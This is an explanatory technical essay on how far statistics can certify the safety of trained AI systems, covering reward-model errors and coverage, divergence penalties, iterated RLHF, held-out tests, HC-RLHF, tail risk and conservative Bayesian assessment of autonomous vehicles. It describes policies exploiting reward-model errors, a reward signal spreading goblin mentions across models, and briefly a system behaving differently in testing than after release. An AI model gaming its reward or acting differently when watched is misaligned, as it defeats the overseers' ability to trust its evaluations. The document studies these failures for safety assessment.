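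The inequality is pessimistic because it counts all errors equally, even harmless ones. Underrating a bad answer does no harm, since it only steers the policy away from that answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. A less obvious one is giving a bad answer a mediocre score, which can slow training if the model initially produces that answer more often than the best one. An average error rate does not distinguish these cases.

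### One answer in ten thousand

Suppose a reward model scores answers to medical questions. Ordinary answers are correct and have a true reward of 1. One answer in 10,000 has a misplaced decimal point and recommends ten times the proper dose, so its true reward is 0. The reward model scores these answers slightly above 1 and scores all others correctly, so its average error is about 0.0001.

A developer tests the reward model on 10,000 comparisons, each between a randomly drawn answer and a fixed, mediocre answer worth 0.5. One answer in 10,000 gives a wrong dose, so the chance that none appears in the test is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 37%. If none appears, the reward model gets every comparison right. Hoeffding's inequality then correctly bounds its error rate at 1.2% with 95% confidence, and an exact calculation for a perfect result correctly bounds it at 0.03%.

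A policy trained to maximise the score now gives the wrong dose every time. Wrong doses are 10,000 times as common in its answers as in the data, and its policy loss is 1, which is 10,000 times the average error of 0.0001. The density-ratio inequality is almost exact here, so a better proof could not tighten it without further information.

More testing of the reward model lowers the bound on policy loss only slowly. To bring the bound down to 0.01 when $\kappa$ is 10,000, the developer would have to show that the average error is at most one in a million, which takes about 3 million comparisons without a single mistake. If $\kappa$ has no upper limit, no number of comparisons is enough.

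### What a divergence penalty rules out

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and that model. If the starting model produced the data in the example, a policy that always gives the wrong dose has a divergence of $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Any limit below 9.2 nats rules out this policy but still allows policies that give the wrong dose some of the time.

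| Answers with the wrong dose | Policy loss | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 nats | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.6 nats | 100 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.9 nats | 2,499 |
| 100% | 1 | 9.2 nats | 9,999 |

Keeping the policy loss below 0.1 would require limiting the policy's divergence from the starting model to 0.6 nats, and published training runs go much further. Song and colleagues measured divergences of 27 to 69 nats in models trained to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. At 27 nats, a policy could give only the kind of answer that the starting model gave once in 500 billion times. Modest changes at every token can also add up to such totals, so a high divergence allows a lot of harm but isn't evidence of it.

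The usual penalty weights are too small to enforce a tight limit on how far the trained policy moves from the starting model. Song and colleagues prove that for scores between −1 and 1, the policy's divergence from the starting model is at most $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Getting this limit below 9.2 nats takes a $\beta$ of about 0.22. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to limits of 20 to 200 nats. A heavier penalty also holds the policy back from good answers that the starting model rarely gives. Even with a perfect reward model, the penalty can lower true reward by up to $\beta$ times the best policy's divergence from the starting model. If that divergence is 5 nats, a $\beta$ of 0.22 could lower true reward by 1.1.

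The KL penalty is weakest when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $M$ is $1/M^2$. If 0.1% of a policy's answers were overrated by a million or more, its KL divergence could be as low as about 0.02 nats. Its predicted reward would rise by about 1,000, while its true reward need not rise at all. Clipping the scores to a fixed range, which Song and colleagues describe as standard practice, prevents this. Clipping doesn't help with the wrong dose, because its score was barely above normal.

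Another option is to change the penalty to the $\chi^2$ divergence, shown in the last column of the table. It squares the density ratio before averaging it, so it rises much faster as a policy concentrates on rare answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) presents a training method based on this divergence that provably resists over-optimisation. The method requires the data to cover only the policy it is compared with, but that policy may be a low standard if the data contain few good answers.

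Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It treats $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an answer's score, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Song and colleagues show that this can fail badly when coverage is incomplete. In their example, there are three possible answers, and the starting model gives only the first two. Suppose those two are equally likely and equally good, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training leaves both scores 0.01 too low, the probability of each falls from 50% to about 45.2%. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which could be arbitrarily bad, since the data contain nothing about it.

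### Two theories that assume coverage

Proofs that a policy trained on human feedback will do well on new prompts need an assumption to fill this gap. Two papers from early 2026 make different assumptions.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume feature coverage, which means that the features of every possible answer are almost a combination of those that varied during training. Any remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$ as the number of prompts $n$ grows. Under these assumptions, the policy's shortfall in reward minus penalty falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of features. The guarantee for ordinary gradient ascent reaches this rate after $n^2$ steps. The stochastic version, which is closer to what developers use, takes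 $n^4$ steps, or $10^{16}$ for 10,000 prompts.

Suppose one feature records whether a dose suits a child's weight, and no training prompt is about children. Adding prompts about adults then does not shrink the leftover part for answers about children's doses. Extra labels do not help either. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) states that if the data miss a feature direction that the best policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover it from labels alone. A developer who had thought of the feature could look for the gap and add prompts about children, but checking the condition in full would require knowing every relevant feature and its value for every possible answer.

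Li and colleagues also prove a stronger result for training data that vary in every feature direction. With enough prompts, training can then recover the true weights exactly. For 32 features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, their formula requires about 60 million prompts for 95% confidence, even in the most favourable case.

The larger difficulty for a learned objective is that Li and colleagues assume the true rewards are available during training. Their theory therefore covers generalisation from training prompts to new prompts, but not the step from human judgements to a reward. They warn that using the guarantees in safety-critical work without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse the case where a developer fits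 a linear reward model to preferences that come from a non-linear reward. Their bound on policy loss then has an additional constant term that more data do not remove.

Tang and colleagues' theory, which appeared in February, explicitly includes the learned reward through the term $C\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$, where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the mean squared error and $C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is the coverage factor. In the dose example, $L_{\text{train}}$ is 0.0001, so its square root is 0.01. For the policy that always gives the wrong dose, $C$ is 100, so the term equals 1, which is the true loss.

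A developer can estimate part of $C$, because a language model assigns a probability to each answer it gives, and the starting model's probability for the same answer is also available. But rare answers with huge ratios dominate the $\chi^2$ divergence, and a sample may contain none of them. There is at least a simple lower limit. Since $1+\chi^2$ is the policy's average density ratio, it is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so

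$$C \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

At 27 nats, $C$ is at least 730,000, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is vacuous unless the typical reward error is below about 1/730,000. With a more realistic typical error of 0.1, the bound becomes vacuous at 4.6 nats. These figures assume that the starting model produced the comparisons. More varied sources could cover the policy better.

Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. If these are 3 and 10, reward errors could grow up to 30-fold. The prompt factor compares the prompts users will send with those raters saw. A developer can't calculate it exactly, having no model that gives the exact probability of a user's question, and doesn't know $L_{\text{train}}$ either.

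### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own answers

Tang and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons closer to what the policy produces. In the dose example, once 1% of the policy's answers contain the wrong dose, 300 new answers from the policy have a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Finding one in the original data with the same confidence takes about 30,000 answers.

Kim and colleagues support this reply with theory. They study a form of DPO that collects a new batch of comparisons from the current policy in each round. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. Ignoring constants, suppose the coverage coefficient is 10,000, the starting policy's parameters are 5 units from the target's, and the developer wants to reduce that distance to 0.1. A method that uses only the starting model's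 answers may need a million comparisons, while collecting fresh batches reduces this to about 40,000.

The first batch still comes from the starting model, so it must be roughly as large as the coverage coefficient, about 10,000 comparisons here. Kim and colleagues avoid this by drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to make the features vary as informatively as possible. Two rounds are then enough. The design would target wrong doses only if one of the features recorded them.

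Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested collecting new labels over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy, a small language model, answered 1,000 instructions, and a larger "gold" reward model labelled the answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained a separate reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model collapsed, with negative gold scores, but after four rounds, policies at similar distances kept positive scores.

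The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every version. In every round, the gap between the two reward models' score distributions widened again once the policy had moved far enough. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) similarly reports that the performance of earlier methods that update the reward model continually "tanks" after some number of batches, although a small change to the policy's update rule prevented this in its experiments.

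These experiments used simulated raters, which were designed never to misjudge what they were supposed to value. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption and note that without it, the policy converges to the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. If human raters overlook the misplaced decimal point, new comparisons reinforce the reward model's mistake, and the policy adds more examples of it as it produces more wrong doses.

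A policy's outputs can also carry a reward error into later training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by the company's models to a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. It therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training spread the mentions to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Mentions rose again in that model, which never had the Nerdy personality.

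Fresh comparisons also describe the policy that produced them. Once the developer retrains the reward model and optimises against it again, the new policy may exploit a different mistake, and its coverage is again unknown. The developer can end this cycle by freezing the policy and having people judge its answers directly, which doesn't require a bound on the reward model's error.

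## Held-out tests of the trained system

Once a developer freezes a policy, people can judge its answers to new prompts, so the reward model's errors and the coverage factor no longer matter. In the dosing example, the policy that always gives the wrong dose would fail its first trial if the assessor checked the dose.

### Why fresh data need no prior

A test on fresh data concerns only the one trained model, whereas a bound computed from training data has to allow for every model that training might have produced. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares each trial to the toss of a biased coin whose bias is the model's unknown failure rate $p$. If the developer commits to the model before anyone draws the test data, and the trials are independent, the number of failures $K$ in $n$ trials follows a binomial distribution, regardless of the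 model's size or how it learned.

After $k$ failures, the upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still give $k$ or fewer failures with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\bar p = \max\{p : P(K \le k \mid n, p) \ge \delta\}.$$

With no failures, the probability in this formula is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 trials and 95% confidence, solving $(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$ gives an upper limit of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.2% for the same data, because its margin also has to cover failure rates near 50%, where results vary most. One failure would raise the exact limit to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. The two limits are closer at high failure rates. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 trials, the exact limit is 47% and Hoeffding's is 50%.

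Langford warns against the common shortcut of adding two standard deviations to the observed failure rate and treating the result as an upper limit. When a test finds no failures, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut gives a limit of 0% however many trials were run.

Langford calls independence the only assumption in this calculation that nobody can verify. The 3,000 trials are not independent if they are 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The assessor then has 30 independent observations, one per prompt. If no answer fails, the 95% limit is 9.5%, and it applies to the share of prompts that would produce at least one failure in 100 answers.

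### Testing several candidates on the same data

Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate models on the same 3,000 trials and releases one that never failed. The correction for choosing among candidates applies to the exact limit too, and raises it to $\ln(100/0.05)/3000$, or about 0.25%.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, showed the effect of omitting this correction. They generated 20 plans for a simulated robot hand to turn over an egg and ran each plan 30 times to calculate an upper limit, with 80% confidence, on the 70th percentile of its cost. They then selected the plan with the lowest limit. Over 500 repetitions, the selected plan's limit held less than 80% of the time. Without a correction, theory guarantees only that it holds with probability at least $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Raising the confidence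 of each limit to 98.9% restored the intended 80%.

These corrections assume that the developer chose all the candidates before seeing any results, but developers often adjust a model after seeing its score and test it again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that this can easily overfit the test data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a way to count the models that could result. A score on 3,000 trials can take 3,001 values, and the developer might respond to each one differently, so the hundredth candidate could be any of $3{,}001^{99}$ models. Applying the same correction to that many models raises the limit for a candidate with no failures from 0.25% to 23%.

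The assessor can avoid most of this increase by revealing less. If the developer learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first pass, only failures can precede a new candidate. There are therefore at most 100 possible candidates, and the limit is 0.25% again.

Using fresh data for every candidate would also work, but it would require a lot of data. By the formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), a developer who wants to estimate the error rates of 100 models to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence needs about 10,400 examples if the models are fixed in advance and share a test set, or about a million if each model gets its own.

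Reusing a test set has done less damage in practice than it could in the worst case. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a test set of 50,000 examples on which researchers had reported hundreds of results. The best models still did well on newly collected data of the same kind. One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, which leaves fewer independent chances for a model to score well by luck. Another is that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, but a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe has only two.

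### Building the test into the training algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed making such tests part of the learning algorithm. They named their framework "Seldonian" after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that receives data $D$ must then satisfy

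$$P(g(a(D)) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta.$$

In one demonstration, the Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. Thomas and colleagues note that the framework does not address harms that the user never considered.

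The probability $\delta$ limits how often a run of the algorithm releases an unsafe model, but the fraction of released models that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose 100 developers each run a Seldonian algorithm with $\delta = 0.1$, and 90 of them get a candidate that is just over the safety limit. About nine of these pass the safety test by luck. If five of the ten safe candidates also pass, nine of the 14 released models are unsafe, even though only 9% of runs released an unsafe model.

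*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which uses human comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. Safe RLHF maximises average reward while trying to keep average cost at or below zero, but gives no probability that it has succeeded. HC-RLHF works in three steps.

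1. Split the prompts into a training part and a test part. The test part had 4,000 prompts in the main experiments.
2. Train a candidate on the first part under a deliberately pessimistic constraint. Its average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must not exceed a threshold $\tau$.
3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts, and score its answers with the cost model. Release the candidate only if

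$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the $m$ answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t distribution. If a candidate fails, the result is "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and 4,000 answers, the margin in the third step, the test, is 0.02 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5, the margin is 0.1, so at a threshold of zero a candidate with an average cost of −0.2 passes and one with −0.05 fails. The guarantee comes entirely from this test. The pessimistic constraint used during training only makes a pass more likely, and is much stricter than the test. With batches of 128 answers, the published settings would require a margin of about half a standard deviation during training, roughly 25 times the test's margin.

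### What the HC-RLHF experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, resampling 1,000 training examples each time and tolerating a failure rate of 10%. They checked each released model on a large held-out dataset and found no unsafe ones. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the tolerated rate. This limit is somewhat optimistic because the trials resampled the same data and so were not fully independent.

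All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same if the developer had skipped the test and released every candidate. The results are evidence that the pessimistic training worked, but not that the test can stop an unsafe model.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a model with 3 billion parameters at five thresholds. Both methods produced safe models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran this comparison once and acknowledge that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate.

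In both experiments, "safe" meant that the average score from the trained cost model was within the threshold. The held-out check therefore tested the statistics but not whether the cost model recognises harm. For a separate check, Chittepu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, rather than people, compare how the 3-billion-parameter models answered 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer as less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties.

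The threshold has no fixed meaning in this design. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, yet a model that had passed with an average cost of −0.2 would then fail with 4.8. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, which gives zero some meaning, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. An assessor would have to use human judgements of individual answers to find out what kind of behaviour a given average cost represents.

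The guarantee also assumes that the prompts people send after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts that seek harmful help and never on others. If such prompts make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.05%. If they make up 20% of prompts after release, the rate rises to 1%, although the model has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues give two examples of how prompts can shift, with harmful prompts becoming more common and users rephrasing requests to evade detection. A system that behaved differently during testing than after release would also break the assumption.

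A larger test set drawn from the same prompts would not solve any of the problems with the cost model, its threshold or the change in conditions after release. If people judged each answer as a pass or a fail, the test would not need the cost model or its threshold. The exact binomial limit would then apply directly, and 3,000 judgements without a failure would support the 0.1% limit above, but still only for prompts and behaviour like those in the test.

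### Averages and rare severe harm

HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that the average cost of the test answers follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for thousands of answers, but not if most of the cost comes from rare events. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and every other answer has a cost of −1. The true average is about +1, so the model is unsafe at a threshold of zero. A test of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of including none of the costly ones. In that case every observed cost is −1 and the model passes, although the nominal failure probability is 10%.

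Chittepu and colleagues also give a version of the test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range of costs instead of the normal approximation. In this example it would be safe but impractical, because its margin would be 339 with 4,000 answers, and reducing the margin to 1 would take about 460 million answers. The costs of real accidents can vary this much, though a learned cost model's scores may never do so.

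Even a perfectly known average can hide severe harm. If 999 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 500, the average is about −0.5, which is acceptable at a threshold of zero. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would give 1,000 severely harmful ones daily. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also object to limits on expected harm because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. They train models on the average outcome among the worst share of answers, a measure called conditional value at risk. In this example, the average score of the worst 0.1% of answers is 500.

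*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, every percentile of cost would be at least as low as the reference model's. The training constraint is weaker, because it adds up the improvements and ignores percentiles that got worse. A model can therefore satisfy it through large improvements in ordinary answers while its worst answers become more harmful. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the worst percentiles more weight. As in HC-RLHF, the costs come from a learned model.

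A held-out test can bound the tail of the cost distribution as well as the average, but the number of trials it needs depends on which quantity is bounded. In Vincent and colleagues' method, the highest cost among 3,000 independent trials is a 95% upper confidence limit on the 99.9th percentile. This limit doesn't show how bad the remaining 0.1% of outcomes are. Their bound on the average cost of the worst outcomes does, but it requires a known maximum cost and far more trials. That bound can fall below the maximum only after about 15,000 trials for the worst 1% of outcomes, or 1.5 million for the worst 0.1%.

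Such tails seem common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found them in all 12 models it tested, though it tested two of them only for excessively long output.

### A guarantee that averages over datasets

A test before release does not cover the policies that run while a developer is still collecting data. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a high-probability guarantee that every policy used during training meets the safety constraints. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that requires fewer assumptions about the problem.

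Their method starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that the developer already accepts as safe and a new policy $\pi$ that may not be. It limits how much more often the deployed policy can choose any action than the safe policy does:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

Increasing $\beta$ moves the capped policy from the safe policy to the new one. To choose $\beta$, the method reweights the outcomes recorded under earlier policies by how likely the capped policy would be to take the same actions. It then adds one imaginary outcome with the worst possible loss to account for the next, unseen case. It raises $\beta$ from a low value and stops just before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$.

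When the capped policy is still close to the safe one, all the weights are about equal. With three failures in 100 recorded trials, adding the imaginary failure gives an estimate of 4 in 101, or 4.0%. This meets a tolerance of 5%, but the exact 95% upper limit for the same data is 7.6%, which does not.

The conformal method can use this evidence because it controls only the average risk over the datasets the developer might have collected. Suppose nine datasets in ten lead to a policy with a 2% failure rate and the tenth leads to one with 32%. The average is 5%, so a 5% guarantee holds, but a developer who had the tenth dataset would get no warning. A bound with 95% confidence would not allow a 10% chance of such an error. Prinster and colleagues consider the average appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in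 a particular case.

The theorem also adds an allowance for instability:

$$\text{expected loss} \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one data point changes. If $\alpha$ is 5%, $B$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the guaranteed limit is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations. In a simulated sequence-design task, the share of invalid designs quickly rose above 80% without the cap, while the method kept it under control.

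### Performance on tasks nobody has tested

A robot may have to work in many warehouses, each with its own layout and floor. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) bounds the share of new tasks on which a fixed policy will meet a performance requirement. The assessor sees only a sample of the possible tasks and, within each one, only a sample of the possible outcomes.

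The method first computes a lower limit on the policy's performance in each sampled task, using the exact binomial calculation if outcomes are successes or failures. It then counts the tasks whose lower limit falls below the required performance. Some of the other limits may be too high by chance, so the final bound also allows for a few such errors.

One grid-world experiment used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs in each. The bound on each task's success rate had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the overall confidence was 99%. If all 1,000 runs in a task succeed, the certified success rate for that task is 99.1%. If all 200 tasks meet the requirement, the formula certifies that at least 92.8% of new tasks will too. If each task's success rate were known exactly, that figure would be 97.7%.

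The 200,000 runs are not independent, because runs in the same task share its conditions. It would therefore be wrong to treat them as independent and claim a failure limit of 0.002% if none failed. At these settings, more runs per task can support a stricter requirement within each task, but only more tasks can raise the 92.8%. An assessor who cares about a single run in a new task, such as a one-off medical decision, can use the ordinary test-set bound, but only with one run from each task.

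The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is doubtful when the tests are run in a simulator. Vincent and colleagues show how to allow for a known difference. If the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one by up to 1 percentage point, an upper limit of 0.1% on the simulated rate becomes 1.1% for the real rate. Setting that 1-point maximum requires evidence from outside the simulator.

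## Operating records and the most pessimistic prior

Operating records come from the conditions a system actually meets, so they avoid the gap between a simulator and reality. They can also be far longer than any test. But the failures that matter most in a safety case are rare, and even a long record may contain none of them.

### Failures too rare for testing

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the exact binomial limit, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, Google's fleet had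 driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Drivers report about 70 times as many injuries as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the injury rate.

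For some software the required failure rate is lower still. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Yet 95% confidence in that rate requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system ten times as reliable would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

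Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the progress made in fixing one program's faults. Its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, but even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity, and they see no way to rule this out except a long failure-free run afterwards.

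### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

If testing alone cannot support a claim, an assessor may want to combine the test results with other evidence, such as how engineers designed and checked the system. Bayes' rule does this, but it requires a complete prior over failure rates, which few assessors could justify.

The part of the prior that an assessor leaves unspecified can decide the result. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, and wants 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the other 10% of the prior is spread evenly over all higher failure rates, two trials without a failure are enough, because at most of those rates the system would probably have failed at once. But the assessor never claimed that a system that fails more than 1 in 10,000 times would fail that often.

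*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that avoids such accidental assumptions. The assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports, and the method finds which of the priors that fit this belief gives the least confidence in the claim.

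Let $\theta$ be the assessor's belief that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher failure rate in the claim. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the most pessimistic prior follows from three facts.

1. Among rates up to $\varepsilon$, the rate $\varepsilon$ itself makes a clean record least likely. The worst prior therefore puts the whole weight $\theta$ there.
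2. Rates between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would also make the claim true, so the worst prior gives them no weight.
3. Among rates above $p$, those only just above it make a clean record most likely. The remaining weight, $1-\theta$, goes there.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Solving for the number of trials gives

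$$n = \ln\!\left(\frac{C\,(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}\right)\Big/\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right).$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $p = 0.001$ and $C = 95\%$. The last column gives the chance that a system with a failure rate of 0.001, which is barely too high, would complete the required trials without a failure.

| Belief that the rate is below 0.0001 | Failure-free trials needed | Confidence after 830 of them | Chance that a bad system passes |
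|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 95% | 44% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 68% | 4% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 19% | 0.3% |
| None stated (exact binomial limit) | 2,995 | 56%, in the classical sense | 5% |

The same 830 trials support a confidence of 95%, 68% or 19%, depending on what the assessor believed beforehand. When the prior belief is 90%, most of the final confidence comes from that belief, because 44% of systems that are just too unreliable would pass the test. An assessor who started at 95% would need no trials. The method is conservative only in how it fills in what the assessor left unstated, so it doesn't protect against a stated belief that is too strong.

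The method does avoid one weakness of Bayesian bounds on reward functions, which is that the true reward function may not be among the hypotheses considered. Every possible failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so the true rate cannot be left out if it stays constant and the trials are independent.

No number of failure-free trials can support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.0001 here, because the stated belief allows the rate to be exactly 0.0001. Claims just above that value require many trials. To claim a rate below 0.00011, the assessor with 90% belief needs about 74,700 trials, compared with 27,200 under the binomial limit.

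The most pessimistic prior for one question may be too optimistic for another. After 100 failure-free trials, the prior derived above gives an average failure rate of 0.00018. A different prior that also fits the 90% belief gives 0.00049, because it puts the remaining weight on a rate of about 1%. An assessor who needs to limit the expected number of failures has to find the most pessimistic prior for that quantity.

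### Results for autonomous vehicles

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to RAND's question and extends it to records that contain failures. In its example, a developer aims to build cars 100 times as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet this aim needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

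The first figure is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, but it depends on being 90% sure that the cars cause fewer than one death in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief might come from a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a simple subsystem by conventional methods and check how many similarly verified systems later had serious faults.

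A failure changes which prior is most pessimistic. It is now usually the one in which a safe system is almost perfect, because such a system would hardly ever have failed. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. In the example with 90% belief, if this rate is one in a million, a single failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660, while the binomial count rises only from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the assessor allows a failure rate of zero, no later record can restore any confidence, because a perfect system could not have failed.

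Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how much of an old version's operating record counts as evidence for a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
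|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. The assessment of the old version started from a 90% belief that it met the developer's aim, whereas the assessment of the new one starts only from a comparison with its predecessor. A much longer record for the old version can even make matters worse, because it is evidence that the old version was exceptionally safe but doesn't remove the doubt that the new one is worse.

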